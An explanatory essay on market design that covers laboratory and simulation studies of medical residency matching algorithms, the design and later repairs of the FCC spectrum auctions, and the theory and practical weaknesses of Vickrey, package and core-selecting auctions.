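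A deal made in advance was therefore less secure than in Newcastle, which gave people less reason to make one. Roth also pointed out that these were two of the smallest markets, each serving a single medical school where the leading students and consultants often knew each other. Students at the London Hospital could legally refuse a post, but an official there told him that refusing was "considered pretty bad form". The same official said that about 70% of matches were between people who had ranked each other first. So perhaps people had learned to adjust their lists or settle matters beforehand, which might have made the results stable, but Roth didn't have the data to check.

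### The experiment

Eight schemes in seven places are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in local custom or the supply of doctors. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth therefore set up small laboratory markets and varied only the algorithm.

Each market had 12 subjects, six playing firms and six playing workers. Half of each side had high productivity and half had low productivity. A high-productivity partner was worth about $15 and a low-productivity partner about $5, with individual differences of up to $1. Unmatched subjects earned nothing. Subjects could match in any of three periods. A match in the first period cost each partner $2, a match in the second cost each $1, and a match in the third cost nothing.

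A firm could make only one offer per period. If everyone waited, several firms might approach the same worker in the last period, and all but one would end up with nobody. So people had good reason to match early, although they would all have saved money if they could have agreed to wait until the last period.

The subjects played ten markets like this. In the next 15, a clearinghouse replaced the final period, and anyone still unmatched submitted a ranking to it. Three sessions used Newcastle's algorithm and three used deferred acceptance with firms proposing. Both groups received the same instructions, which did not explain how either algorithm worked.

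Subjects together paid an average of $5.46 per market for early matches in the first five markets and $7.74 in the next five. They would have paid $24 if everyone had matched in the first period. When the clearinghouse began operating, early matching initially fell by about the same amount under both algorithms, but in the last five markets the average cost was $6.14 under Newcastle's algorithm and $1.74 under deferred acceptance.

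Low types almost stopped matching early under both algorithms, because their main worry had been ending up unmatched and both clearinghouses matched most people. High types also worried about getting a low partner, which would cost them about $10. Newcastle's algorithm produced 0.84 such mismatches per market, compared with 0.20 under deferred acceptance, so under Newcastle's it was worth paying a dollar or two to match early and avoid that risk.

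The experiment also showed how participants move from early matching to a clearinghouse, which is hard to observe in the field because people hide early deals that break the rules. Many high types kept trying to match early, although Roth had supposed that most participants would try a new clearinghouse and judge it by its results. Some failed because others had matched first, and so ended up in the clearinghouse by accident. Under deferred acceptance their experience was good, and workers learned from it before firms did. From the 20th market on, high workers rejected every first-period offer, although firms were still making them.

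This is good evidence that the algorithm alone can produce the difference between Newcastle and Edinburgh, though three sessions of each is a small sample and the effect depends on the stakes. In five other sessions, Kagel and Roth cut the value of a match between two high types by $5. Early matching among high types then fell by about half as soon as they introduced either clearinghouse, and the later divergence between the two did not appear. An unstable algorithm may do little harm where a bad match matters little, and we can't learn from the experiment how much a bad match harmed a doctor in Newcastle.

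Stability does not guarantee success either. Kagel and Roth mention that Vancouver law firms left a stable match in 1995, while firms in Ontario and Alberta kept using the same mechanism.

### Software in place of people

The experiment did not explain the London Hospital and Cambridge schemes. Ünver (2001), in *Backward unraveling over time*, studied them with a similar market in which software replaced people. He used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with a pool of random strategies, each a string of digits specifying when to make or accept an early offer and what list to submit. The strategies play against one another, and the program copies the most successful, combines parts of good ones, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. Ünver ran 40 generations without a clearinghouse and then 120 with one, and averaged the results of 30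 such runs.

In the long run, early matching nearly disappeared under deferred acceptance and under the linear programming schemes, even though the linear programming schemes are unstable. Priority-based schemes, like Newcastle's, did worst. The linear programming schemes succeeded because participants submitted false preference lists, and they lost their advantage when Ünver allowed only truthful ones.

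In equilibrium theory, Newcastle's rule looks better than the linear programming schemes. Ünver proved that in this market Newcastle's rule has an equilibrium in which nobody matches early and no high type gets a low partner. It only requires high types to leave low types off their lists. He also proved that the linear programming schemes have no comparable equilibrium, given the weights he used and binding early contracts. But Kagel and Roth's subjects did not reach that equilibrium under Newcastle's rule. High firms in the clearinghouse listed an average of 5.79 of the six workers, when they needed to list only three.

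Ünver then tested all three kinds of scheme on people, in nine sessions modelled on Kagel and Roth's. *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms* reports that linear programming was not significantly better than Newcastle's rule at preventing early matches. Compared with deferred acceptance, early matching in the last five markets cost $0.97 more per market under linear programming and $1.77 more under Newcastle's rule. With just three sessions of each scheme, these differences are significant only at the 10% level.

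Ünver also ran the genetic algorithm on the same markets. To match the laboratory experiments more closely, he started it with honest lists when the clearinghouse opened. Over 25 markets, the number in a human session, deferred acceptance again did best, followed by linear programming and then Newcastle's rule. In much longer runs, linear programming caught up with deferred acceptance.

Ünver concluded that nothing inherent in the linear programming schemes explains their success in the short run. This makes it more plausible that social pressure held these small markets together, as Roth suggested, but the experiments did not test his explanation. They also do not rule out slow learning. The London scheme ran twice a year in 1974 and 1975, and at that rate it would have run more than 50 times by 2001, giving its consultants far more practice than anyone in a laboratory.

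In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Roth inferred from the simulations that genetic algorithms with a wide set of strategies "might learn to manipulate the unstable mechanisms more thoroughly" than the human subjects had. Ünver's papers support this cautious claim but not a stronger one. The software successfully manipulated linear programming, which reduced early matching, but under the priority rules it kept making more early deals. It also had 120 rounds with a clearinghouse, while people had 15. In runs as short as the human sessions, linear programming did not perform as well as deferred acceptance for the software either, so the extra practice may account for much of the difference.

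## The American spectrum auctions from 1994 and the repairs made to them

Roth could study more than forty years of medical matches before he replaced their algorithm, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and telecommunications, had never held an auction when Congress told it in August 1993 to start selling radio licences within a year. The FCC had long awarded licences after hearings in which rival applicants argued over who would serve the public best. When these became too slow and costly, Congress replaced them with lotteries in 1982. The lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, according to *The Greatest Auction in History* by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie. Applicants needed no qualifications. Milgrom recalls that at best a winner quickly resold the licence to a real telephone company, and at worst held it for years while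 consumers went without service.

Under the 1993 law, the auctions were supposed to put the spectrum to efficient use, bring in new technology quickly, spread licences among many kinds of applicant (including small and rural firms) and recover some of the spectrum's value for the public. The FCC opened its first sale on 25 July 1994.

### What theorists could tell the FCC

The FCC gave the planning to a team of its own economists under Evan Kwerel, who looked for guidance in the academic literature and cited several of Milgrom's papers. Milgrom thinks the literature offered little guidance on the detailed choices. Most auction models described the sale of a single item, but the FCC had thousands of licences to sell, and what a company would pay for one depended on which others it got. A Minneapolis licence was worth more to a company that already had Chicago, while two licences for the same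 city on different frequencies could often replace each other. McAfee and McMillan, who both advised on the design, wrote in 1996 that no theorem specified the best auction for such a sale and that nobody should expect one.

Theorists often had good arguments on both sides of the broad choices, such as whether bidding should be open or sealed. Bidders had to estimate what a licence would earn, and the highest bidder tends to be the one whose estimate is most over-optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse, and sensible bidders protect themselves by bidding less. In an open auction they can learn from each other's bids and be less cautious. Milgrom and Robert Weber had proved in 1982 that under certain conditions this raises the average price. But open bidding also makes collusion easier, because a group that has agreed to keep prices low can see at once when a member breaks the agreement.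 The theory did not show which effect was larger. The FCC chose open bidding. Alexandrova and Northcott point out in *Progress in Economics* that McMillan called this a judgement but never explained in detail what it was based on.

The FCC also had to decide whether to sell the licences one after another or all at once. Most of the economists initially preferred to sell them in sequence. But a company that wants one of two identical licences must then decide how much to bid for the first without knowing what the second will cost. Companies also disagreed about the order, proposing largest to smallest, smallest to largest, east to west and west to east. McAfee and colleagues report that no single sequence won much support because each company wanted to settle its own most important markets first. Selling hundreds of licences in sequence within a month or two would also have meant selling dozens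 a day, which would have given companies only hours to reconsider billion-dollar decisions that normally take them weeks.

### A charity auction with new rules

Pacific Bell, a regional telephone company, hired Milgrom and Robert Wilson to advise it. Milgrom got the idea for their design from "silent" auctions at charity events, where guests write rising bids on a sheet of paper beside each item. A guest can begin with the item she likes best and move to another if the price gets too high. But Milgrom had also seen guests wait until the last few seconds to write a bid that nobody had time to answer. He expected spectrum bidders to do this much more, with billions of dollars at stake.

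The simultaneous multiple round auction offers all the licences at once and takes bids in rounds. In each round, bidders submit their bids without seeing the others', and a new bid must beat the best previous one by a minimum amount. The auctioneer then announces the results and gives everyone time to think. All licences stay open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. A last-second bid is pointless because rivals can always answer it in another round.

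Suppose two radio licences, North and South, are up for auction, and Dora, Emil and Fay, who earlier bid for a painting, each want one. Dora values North at 50 and South at 40. Emil wants only North, which he values at 45, and Fay wants only South, which she values at 20. Bids rise in steps of 5, and anyone who isn't currently the high bidder on a licence bids for the one that would give them the larger gain at the next price.

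| Round | What happens | Best bid, North | Best bid, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dora and Emil tie on North and Dora wins the draw; Fay bids for South | Dora, 5 | Fay, 5 |
| 2 | Emil raises | Emil, 10 | Fay, 5 |
| 3 | Dora raises | Dora, 15 | Fay, 5 |
| 4 | Emil raises | Emil, 20 | Fay, 5 |
| 5 | Dora switches to South | Emil, 20 | Dora, 10 |
| 6 | Fay raises | Emil, 20 | Fay, 15 |
| 7 | Dora goes back to North | Dora, 25 | Fay, 15 |
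| 8 | Emil raises | Emil, 30 | Fay, 15 |
| 9 | Dora switches to South again | Emil, 30 | Dora, 20 |
| 10 | Nobody bids, and the auction ends | Emil, 30 | Dora, 20 |

The two licences go to people who value them at 85 in total, the most that any assignment could achieve.

Preston McAfee, who was advising another potential bidder, AirTouch Communications, had proposed a similar design, except that bidding on each licence would end separately, after a certain number of rounds without a new bid on it. Milgrom objected that this rule could force bidders to decide too early whether to switch. If bidding closed after three rounds without a new bid, South would close after round 4 and go to Fay for 5, although Dora had no reason to leave North until round 5. Dora and Emil would then bid against each other for North until Dora won it at 45. Emil would get nothing, and the total value would fall to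 70.

Keeping bidding open on all the licences gives each bidder a reason to wait and see what the others will pay, and if they all wait, nobody bids. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, had already proposed giving the auction some chance of ending at any time, but it could then end before the right bidder had bid. Milgrom and Wilson instead proposed an activity rule, under which a bidder that wants to buy a lot of spectrum late in the auction has to bid for a lot of it early.

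In the first auctions, a bidder had to be active on a third of the licences it hoped to win, then on two thirds, and finally on all of them. It counted as active on a licence if it held the highest bid or placed a new one. A loose requirement makes it easy for bidders to switch between licences, but if the FCC had kept it at a third, prices could have stalled while bidders still wanted about three times as many licences as were on sale.

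Simple theory also helped with the size of the steps between bids. Halving the step roughly doubles the length of the auction, so the FCC needed to know how much harm large steps would do. Milgrom argued that a licence goes to the wrong bidder only when the two highest values are less than one step apart. Both the chance of this and the resulting loss are roughly proportional to the step, so the expected loss is proportional to the step squared. With steps of 10%, the expected loss is only around 1%. The argument persuaded most of the economists, but the FCC and the companies still distrusted large steps, and the FCC settled on steps that grew when bidding was heavy.

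Milgrom had the design programmed in Excel to show that bidders could use it. Each bidder had a spreadsheet that checked its bids against the rules, and the auctioneer's spreadsheet collected the bids, checked them again and sent back the results. This convinced the FCC's staff, who recommended the design to the chairman, Reed Hundt. The full rules eventually ran to more than 130 pages.

### Plott's laboratory test-beds

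Plott worked on the auctions from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994. In *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, Plott (1997) describes how experiments contributed to the rules, the software and the running of the first sales. He and his colleagues ran small test-bed auctions in which students bid for real money. They told each student what a licence was worth to him or her, so they could check whether the right people had won.

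Some of the experimental results were not in the theory. When prices rose continuously and bidders dropped out one by one, some students stayed in just to make a rival pay more, although they risked winning a licence they didn't want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when students could see who was still bidding. An auctioneer could try to hide this information, but if everyone was in the same room, the click of a key might reveal it.

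In the FCC's early auctions, companies bid from booths, and observers could sometimes tell real bids from fake ones. *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (Guala 2007) quotes an account by the economist Peter Cramton, who advised one of the bidders. Companies that already held the best bid would go into the booth and pretend to place another, to hide which bids were theirs. But real bidders usually asked for written confirmation, which an assistant carried across the room in full view. In round 18 the FCC began offering confirmations to everyone, but the sheet was folded differently for a real bid.

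Plott also found that the effect of one rule often depended on the others and on how the software applied them. The team therefore tested complete versions of the auction, in three stages. Caltech students first bid using the FCC's software. The researchers then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for instance by withdrawing and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of what they did. Finally, a separate program repeated all the calculations to check the FCC's results. Plott later said that "you can't imagine exactly what has to be done until you actually see it" (*The Science of Economics*, Caltech Magazine, 2015).

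During the first real auction, Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC on when to intervene. His experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee knew it could safely change the pace.

The experimenters also used their laboratory data to judge whether the licences had gone to the companies that valued them most. Prices in the real auction had moved much as they did in laboratory auctions with similar features, and those laboratory auctions had been efficient. This evidence is indirect, because the experimenters had to guess what the licences were worth to the companies to make the comparison.

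### What the FCC and others had to repair

Between 1994 and 1996 the FCC held seven auctions, sold several thousand licences and raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences sold for similar prices. In the second sale of paging frequencies, which offered six bands in each of five regions, bidders put together four complete national sets.

The FCC's rules already drew on Australia's 1993 sale of satellite-television licences, in which a newcomer withdrew its own winning bids one after another. The models assume that a winner pays what it owes, but the Australian government had asked for no deposit, so a winner could withdraw without paying anything. The defaults and resales delayed pay television by nearly a year. The FCC therefore took a payment from each bidder in advance and deducted a penalty if the bidder withdrew. In the second paging sale,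 a bidder withdrew after trying and failing to game the auction. The licence resold at a low price, but the penalty roughly covered the difference.

Other problems appeared only once the auctions were running. Bids were in the millions of dollars, so the last three digits hardly affected the price, and bidders used them to send messages. The digits could identify the bidder or give the number of a market where the bidder would retaliate if a rival kept bidding against it. In 1997 the FCC moved to fine one company, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for such signals, which it saw as an invitation to collude. The models had assumed that bidders act alone and that a bid is only an offer to pay. The FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts, so they could no longer use the last digits to send messages.

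The FCC's most expensive mistake was letting winning bidders pay in instalments. In 1996 it sold the C block, licences reserved for smaller companies, and gave the winners ten years to pay. Several of the largest winners couldn't pay and went bankrupt. In the models, a bidder bears the full loss if it pays too much, but a new company with little money of its own could bid high, keep the licence if it rose in value and go bankrupt if it fell. The FCC stopped offering instalment plans in 1997.

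A smaller repair changed how the activity rule measured activity. In the first auction the FCC counted licences, although some covered far more people than others. It then began using units based on a licence's bandwidth and the population it covered. But Mexico's capital made up so much of the country that a company could hardly switch between it and other areas, so the Mexican regulators gave licences artificial sizes, with 24 for Mexico City, 12 for Guadalajara and between 1 and 6 for the rest.

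Countries that adopted open auctions could still get poor results. In 2000 Switzerland offered four licences in an ascending auction, and nine bidders came forward. The weaker ones doubted they could beat the established companies, and the government allowed companies to bid jointly. By the time the auction was due to start, only four bidders were left, so none needed to compete. The government tried to postpone the sale, but it hadn't reserved the right to do so, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what it had hoped.

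The FCC has since changed its main format as well. Between 2019 and 2022 it sold mobile spectrum mostly through clock auctions, in which the auctioneer raises the price of a group of interchangeable licences and bidders state how many they want.

### A theorem six years later

Shortly after the FCC's fourth auction, Australian regulators came to Washington with a proposal for "postage stamp" licences. Each would cover a thin slice of spectrum in a tiny area, and companies would combine the ones they needed. Milgrom saw that in a simultaneous multiple round auction, a company might win some of these licences and then find the rest too expensive, which is known as the exposure problem. He set out to find when the auction would be free of this risk.

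Milgrom's answer, published in 2000, depends on whether the licences are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for some never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. He proved that if this is true for every bidder, and each bids straightforwardly, going in every round for the licences it would most like to buy at current prices, then the final assignment is approximately efficient and the prices approximately balance supply and demand. Both conclusions would hold exactly if some licences were worth less to the bidders, by no more than one bid increment.

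The reason is that prices only go up. A company that holds the best bid for a licence wanted it at that price, and since then only the prices of other licences can have risen. If the licences are substitutes, the company still wants it. When Dora bid for South in round 9, for example, no later increase in the price of North could have made her regret it. Milgrom points out that the same logic makes deferred acceptance work. It can fail in the medical match when there are couples, and it can fail here when a company wants one licence only if it can also get the neighbouring one.

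This proof explains why the auction can work, but it doesn't show that straightforward bidding is best for any bidder. A company that wants many licences may do better by giving up one of them early, so that the bidding stops while the others are still cheap. The 1994 licences also didn't fully meet the condition. McAfee, McMillan and two colleagues found signs in the bids that neighbouring licences were worth more together. So the FCC's auctions had gone well in a market that the theorem doesn't cover.

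### The dispute over credit

In their 1996 article, McAfee and McMillan wrote that the FCC had chosen an untried kind of auction because theorists predicted it would bring more competitive bidding and a better match of licences to firms. They also quoted *Fortune*, which called the auctions a triumph for game theory. In a later account with Wilkie, they described the economists' role more modestly, as using existing theory to find the most important factors and building a workable system around them: "Theory, then, is a guide, not a destination." Milgrom likewise notes that the auctions succeeded without any deep theoretical explanation of why they should.

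The modest version fits the record better. No theorem covered the FCC's 1994 auction. But the activity rule came from working out what bidders would do if they were free to wait, which is game-theoretic reasoning even without a proof. Milgrom's argument about the size of bid steps was the same kind of reasoning.

The philosophers of science Alexandrova and Northcott give much more of the credit to experiments. They argue that an auction model works like a sentence with a blank in it, such as "open auctions reduce the winner's curse under conditions ...". The model's own conditions, such as perfectly rational bidders with no budget limits, did not hold in the real auction, and nobody could solve a model without them. The designers therefore had to find other conditions that would produce the same result. They say Plott's tests did this by finding one combination of rules and software that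 worked. Alexandrova and Northcott also doubt that anyone could have predicted the result by adding up each rule's separate effects, because those effects changed when the rules were combined.

Guala also argues that economists can't simply assume companies will behave as rationally as the models require, so market designers have to create conditions in which they do. Part of the solution in the American auctions was to have economists on both sides, with the main bidders hiring game theorists to advise them. The bidding may therefore have resembled the theory partly because theorists helped plan it.

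Plott's later tests came after the FCC had already chosen open bidding and ruled out bids for packages of licences. The tests can explain why the detailed rules and software worked, but not why the FCC made those earlier choices. Experiments might have helped more if the FCC had paid closer attention to them. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* discusses a review of the FCC's first 12 years of auctions by the experimental economists Porter and Smith, who wrote that the retaliatory bids and other tactics that surprised the FCC had already appeared many times in laboratories.

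The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah objects to both accounts. In *A tale of two auctions* (2008), he uses the FCC's archives to argue that commercial funding determined how far economists took part and what they did. Since game theory could not settle which format was best, he concludes that the companies' interests played a major role in the choice. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) report Guala's reply that theoretical and experimental arguments did help to establish the chosen design as better than its main competitor. Santos and Rodrigues think both economics and company interests probably contributed.

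Much evidence shows that companies tried to influence the design. They paid for much of the advice the FCC received, and each wanted the licences sold in the order that suited it. MCI, the only major telephone company that owned no spectrum, lobbied for a single national licence. McAfee and colleagues say that academic economists were generally unwilling to support a client's aims against the public interest, but McAfee was himself a paid adviser. Advisers also helped their clients during the sales. In December 1994 Milgrom said on CNN that Pacific Bell expected to win in California and that other bidders would be discouraged by its determination. This evidence shows that companies had influence, but not that the final design favoured any of them. Their quarrels over the order of sale helped the case for a simultaneous auction, which needs no order.

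Nik-Khah also disputes that the auctions succeeded. In a passage that Santos and Rodrigues quote at length, he points to defaults and the delays they caused, slow progress in rural areas, "small" businesses financed by large telephone companies, and a wave of mergers and bankruptcies that left licences in few hands.

The designers give some support to his complaint about small businesses. In the first paging sale, the FCC gave small firms and other favoured groups a 25% discount, and they won no licences. In the second, it raised the discount to 40%, and they won every licence it applied to. But McAfee and colleagues observe that some of these firms seem to have been created to take advantage of the discount, and that, after the discount, they paid only slightly less than other bidders for similar licences.

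The defaults had more to do with payment terms than with the bidding rules, and the FCC changed those terms. The cause of the mergers is harder to identify. The FCC later abolished its limit on how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, so licences might have become concentrated under any auction format.

In 1998 Cramton took the small number of resales as a sign that the licences had gone to the right companies. But he conceded that nobody could say exactly how efficient the auctions were, since companies keep their valuations secret, and that any auction would compare well with the hearings and lotteries. Even Nik-Khah accepts that the auctions raised a great deal of money, which the 1993 law had made a secondary goal.

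## Package bidding and the truthful auction that regulators rarely use

Milgrom's theorem about the simultaneous multiple round auction doesn't cover complements, which are items worth more together than separately. In a simple example from Roth, two licences, North and South, are worth $100 million each to Dora if she gets both, but only $50 million if she gets just one. The pair is worth 200 to her, so she can afford to bid well above 50 for each. Suppose she holds the best bid on both at 80 when Emil, who wants only South, raises its price to 110. If Dora stops, she pays 80 for a licence worth 50. If she goes on, winning South would add 150 to the value of what she has, so she has reason to bid up to 150 for it. But at any price above 120, she would pay more for the pair than it is worth to her.

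A bidder who foresees this exposure problem may never bid above 50. If Emil and Fay each value one licence at 60, they then win one each, and the total value is 120 when it could have been 200.

Dora would be safe if she could make a single bid for the pair and win either both licences or neither. Economists discussed such package bids before the first American auction, but they expected new difficulties. With *n* licences there are 2ⁿ − 1 packages, so ten licences make 1,023. The set of bids that brings in the most money can be very hard to compute. Bidders might also get around the activity rule by "parking" their bids on packages that had little chance of winning.

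Package bids also put small bidders at a disadvantage. Suppose Dora has bid 100 for the pair, while Emil values North and Fay values South at 70 each. Emil and Fay have each bid 40, so they must add more than 20 between them to beat Dora. Each would like the other to pay it. If both hold out, Dora wins, although the licences are worth 140 to Emil and Fay together. This is called the threshold problem, and it favours companies that want national coverage over those that want one region.

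### Testing package bids in the laboratory

Theory could not show whether the exposure problem or the threshold problem would do more harm, and there were no field data because no government had run a comparable auction. The firm Cybernomics compared the two formats in experiments for the FCC, which Banks, Olson and colleagues describe in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*. University of Arizona students bid for ten fictitious licences, and the researchers varied how much extra value came from combining licences. They measured efficiency as the total value of the licences to the students who won them, as a percentage of the highest total possible.

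| Extra value from combining licences | Simultaneous multiple round auction | Package auction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Low | 80.6% | 96.2% |
| Medium | 79.0% | 96.1% |
| High | 77.1% | 98.0% |

At least one student lost money in about 80% of the multiple round auctions with complements, while nobody lost money in the package auctions. These losses also explain why the multiple round format raised more revenue despite being less efficient, since some of that revenue came from students who had paid for incomplete sets. However, the package auctions were slow. They took 29 rounds on average, compared with 9 for the multiple round auctions, and more than 60% of them went on for as many as 20 rounds with no change in the winners or the revenue.

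The researchers then tried to provoke the threshold problem. In one set of tests, one bidder valued a large package at 350, while several bidders valued smaller packages covering the same licences at 430 in total. The package auction's efficiency fell to 78–79% in four of five auctions. When the researchers cut the large bidder's value to 301, which left the small bidders more to share, efficiency rose to 100% in both auctions. The multiple round auction did worse throughout, at 59–70%. But in another set, where nearly all the rivals wanted single licences, the multiple round auction reached 100% every time, while the package auction ranged from 91% to 100%. There were few tests, and some had only one auction per condition. Banks and colleagues concluded that choosing between the formats might require knowing more about bidders' values than anyone could find out beforehand.

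Two of the researchers, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith, had helped design an early package auction for airport slots in 1982, so they were not neutral about the idea. The large gains in the table also depend on the values the researchers gave the students. The experiments show that package bids can prevent serious losses when complements matter a great deal, but they don't show how much complements mattered to telephone companies. The FCC moved cautiously. Its rules for a package auction scheduled for 2002 drew largely on a proposal by Milgrom and limited each bidder to twelve packages.

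### How Comcast managed its exposure

In 2006 the FCC sold a large block of mobile spectrum without package bids. Milgrom, Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin advised the cable company Comcast, which wanted at least 20 megahertz in every major American city, about two ninths of everything on sale. They were told to buy nothing if the total cost would exceed a fixed budget. Because Comcast had to bid on each license separately, it was highly exposed to the risk of winning some of the licenses and being unable to afford the rest.

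The advisers reduced the risk by forecasting how high prices would go. In a big spectrum auction, the major bidders often have fixed budgets and spend all of them, so the final licence prices add up to roughly the sum of the budgets. The advisers could estimate that sum long before the end. In each round, they added the best bids from the previous round to the new bids on other licences, which gave the amount that bidders would owe if all those bids won. A company that holds one licence at 20 and bids 30 for another, for example, is risking 50. The total rises steadily at first, then levels off once companies reach their limits, because they can then bid more for one licence only by giving up on another.

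While prices were low, Comcast bid for everything it needed. If the forecast had come out too high, Comcast would have stopped bidding and resold whatever it had won, at a small loss because prices were low. The forecast correctly indicated that Comcast could afford the whole set, and Comcast bought it.

Milgrom concludes that designers shouldn't exaggerate worst-case exposure when they choose between auction formats. The students in Arizona could not have used his method because they had no budget limits to estimate, and they also had no expert advisers, so their losses may overstate the danger to a large company. But Comcast is a single success, described by one of the people responsible for it, and a bidder can use the method only if its rivals' budgets limit their bids and it can resell what it doesn't want. Milgrom accepts that exposure is sometimes too serious to manage this way, and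 that the auctioneer then needs to allow package bids.

### The Vickrey payment

A package auction needs a rule for what the winners pay. If they pay what they bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than their true value. The Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to many items, removes this reason. Each bidder reports a value for every package it might want, and the auctioneer chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value. A winner then pays the loss its presence causes to the other bidders:

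*payment* = *A* − *B*

Here *A* is the highest total value the other bidders could get without this bidder, and *B* is the total value they get when this bidder takes part. In the earlier painting sale, the others could have had 70 without Dora and got nothing with her, so she paid 70, the second-highest bid.

Honesty is a dominant strategy. If *v* is the true value of what a bidder wins, the bidder's gain is *v* − *A* + *B*. The bidder can't affect *A*, which depends only on the other bidders' reports, so it wants *v* + *B* to be as large as possible. The auctioneer maximises the total reported value, which equals *v* + *B* if the bidder reports honestly. A false report can't make *v* + *B* larger, and may make it smaller by leading the auctioneer to maximise a different total.

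Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* also presents a theorem that, under weak assumptions, the Vickrey auction is the only one that makes honesty a dominant strategy, always gives the items to those who value them most, and neither charges nor pays the losers. A designer who insists on all of these properties therefore has to accept the auction's other properties too.

### What goes wrong with complements

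Suppose Dora will pay $2 billion for North and South together and nothing for either alone, while Emil and Fay each want one licence and value it at $2 billion. The auctioneer gives one licence to Emil and one to Fay, for a total value of $4 billion. Without Emil, the highest total value the other bidders could get is $2 billion. With him there, Fay still gets $2 billion of value, so Emil pays the difference, which is zero. By the same calculation Fay also pays nothing, and the government receives nothing for the two licences. If it had sold them as a single lot, each of the three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion.

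If Fay had not bid, Emil and Dora would have competed and the government would have earned $2 billion. Her entry therefore costs the government that $2 billion, whereas in an ordinary auction more bidders can only help the seller.

Losing bidders can exploit this by colluding. Suppose Emil and Fay now each value a licence at only 0.5. If everyone is honest, Dora wins the pair and pays 1. But if Emil and Fay both bid 2, they win and pay nothing, as before. Neither could profit from doing this alone, because if Emil bid 2 and Fay stayed at 0.5, he would win but pay 1.5 for a licence worth 0.5 to him. This is consistent with the theorem about honesty, which covers only bidders acting separately.

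A single company could do this alone by registering under two names. If it valued one licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1, it could bid 2 under each name and win both licences for nothing. The rule also discourages useful mergers. In the first example, if Emil and Fay combined their companies before the auction, they would have to outbid Dora as one bidder and pay 2, so they would merge only if it made the licences worth at least another $2 billion to them.

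All of these problems disappear if Dora is willing to pay 1 for each licence separately. Emil and Fay then pay 1 each, and the government earns 2. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that none of the problems arise when every bidder regards the items as substitutes. If even one bidder doesn't, the other bidders can have values that produce all of them. Package bidding is meant for markets with complements, where the Vickrey auction is least reliable.

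Other difficulties can arise even without complements:

- **Budgets.** Suppose Dora values one licence at 1 and two at 2, but can't bid more than 1.2 for any package. Emil bids 0.8 for one licence, and Fay will bid either 1.1 or nothing. If Fay bids nothing, Dora should bid under 0.4 for a single licence, so that her bid of 1.2 for the pair wins. If Fay bids 1.1, Dora should bid over 0.8 for a single licence. She therefore has no dominant strategy, although with honest bids and no limit she would pay only 0.8 in either case.
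- **Computation.** Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that the rule requires the best possible assignment, which no computer may be able to find in a complex sale. The proof of honesty depends on it too. If the computer finds only a fairly good assignment, a bidder may gain from a false report that leads it to a better one.
- **Secrecy.** Michael Rothkopf and two colleagues argued in 1990 that companies would hesitate to reveal their true values, because others might use them in later dealings. Governments have a related worry. After a second-price sale of spectrum in New Zealand, Roth recounts, American officials thought it unwise to let the public see companies paying less than they had offered.
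- **Unequal prices.** Suppose two identical licences are for sale. Emil bids 12 for one and 13 for both, and Fay bids 12 for one and 20 for both. They get one each, but Emil pays 8 and Fay pays 1.

Ausubel and Milgrom regard the low revenue as decisive in most practical cases. They don't think complexity can be the whole explanation, because Chile has used other package auctions to buy school milk and London has used them for bus routes. Secrecy doesn't always matter either, since people routinely tell eBay the most they would pay. The Vickrey auction has had some use outside government, and by 2014 Facebook was using it to sell advertisements. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, goes further than Ausubel and Milgrom. He argues that research has limited practical value if it insists on keeping honesty a dominant strategy and compromises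 on other practical issues to do so.

### Making honesty a goal instead of a requirement

Dora has a good reason to complain when Emil and Fay get their licences for nothing. She offered 2 for the pair, and she and the government would both have been better off dealing with each other. An outcome is in what economists call the core if no group of participants could do better by dealing only among themselves, which is close to what stability means in a matching market. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) proposed an auction with rising package bids that reaches the core, at the lowest revenue the core allows, if everyone bids straightforwardly. When the items are substitutes, straightforward bidding is also an equilibrium.

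Robert Day and Milgrom then required a core outcome and asked how small they could make the incentive to misreport. Theorists had generally done the reverse, as Goeree and Lien (2016) observe, treating incentives as the first constraint and institutional or political needs as secondary. In Day and Milgrom's core-selecting auctions, the winning bids have the highest possible total, nobody pays more than they bid, and the winners together pay at least as much as any other group offered for the same items.

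In the example, Emil and Fay would have to pay 2 between them, say 1 each. Each would have paid nothing under the Vickrey rule, and this difference of 1 is the most that either could gain by misreporting. The differences for all the bidders add up to total payments minus total Vickrey payments. The auctioneer can't change the Vickrey payments, so the total incentive to misreport is smallest when revenue is as low as the core allows.

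The remaining incentive to underbid may be large. Suppose the auctioneer raises Emil's and Fay's Vickrey payments by equal amounts until they total 2. If Emil bids 1 and Fay honestly bids 2, their Vickrey payments are 0 and 1, so Emil ends up paying 0.5 and Fay 1.5. Emil pays half what he would if he bid honestly. But if both try this and bid 0.9, the licences go to Dora, who values them least. The threshold problem returns in a milder form, because a bidder who understates its value saves less than it would if it paid its own bid.

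Regulators usually combined this pricing rule with the combinatorial clock auction, a three-step design that Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Milgrom proposed in 2006. It became one of the most widely used formats for selling spectrum.

1. The auctioneer announces a price for each item, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price of anything that too many bidders ask for, until demand no longer exceeds supply.
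2. Bidders may then submit a limited number of further package bids, which have to be consistent with what they asked for earlier.
3. A computer finds the winning combination among all the bids and calculates core prices.

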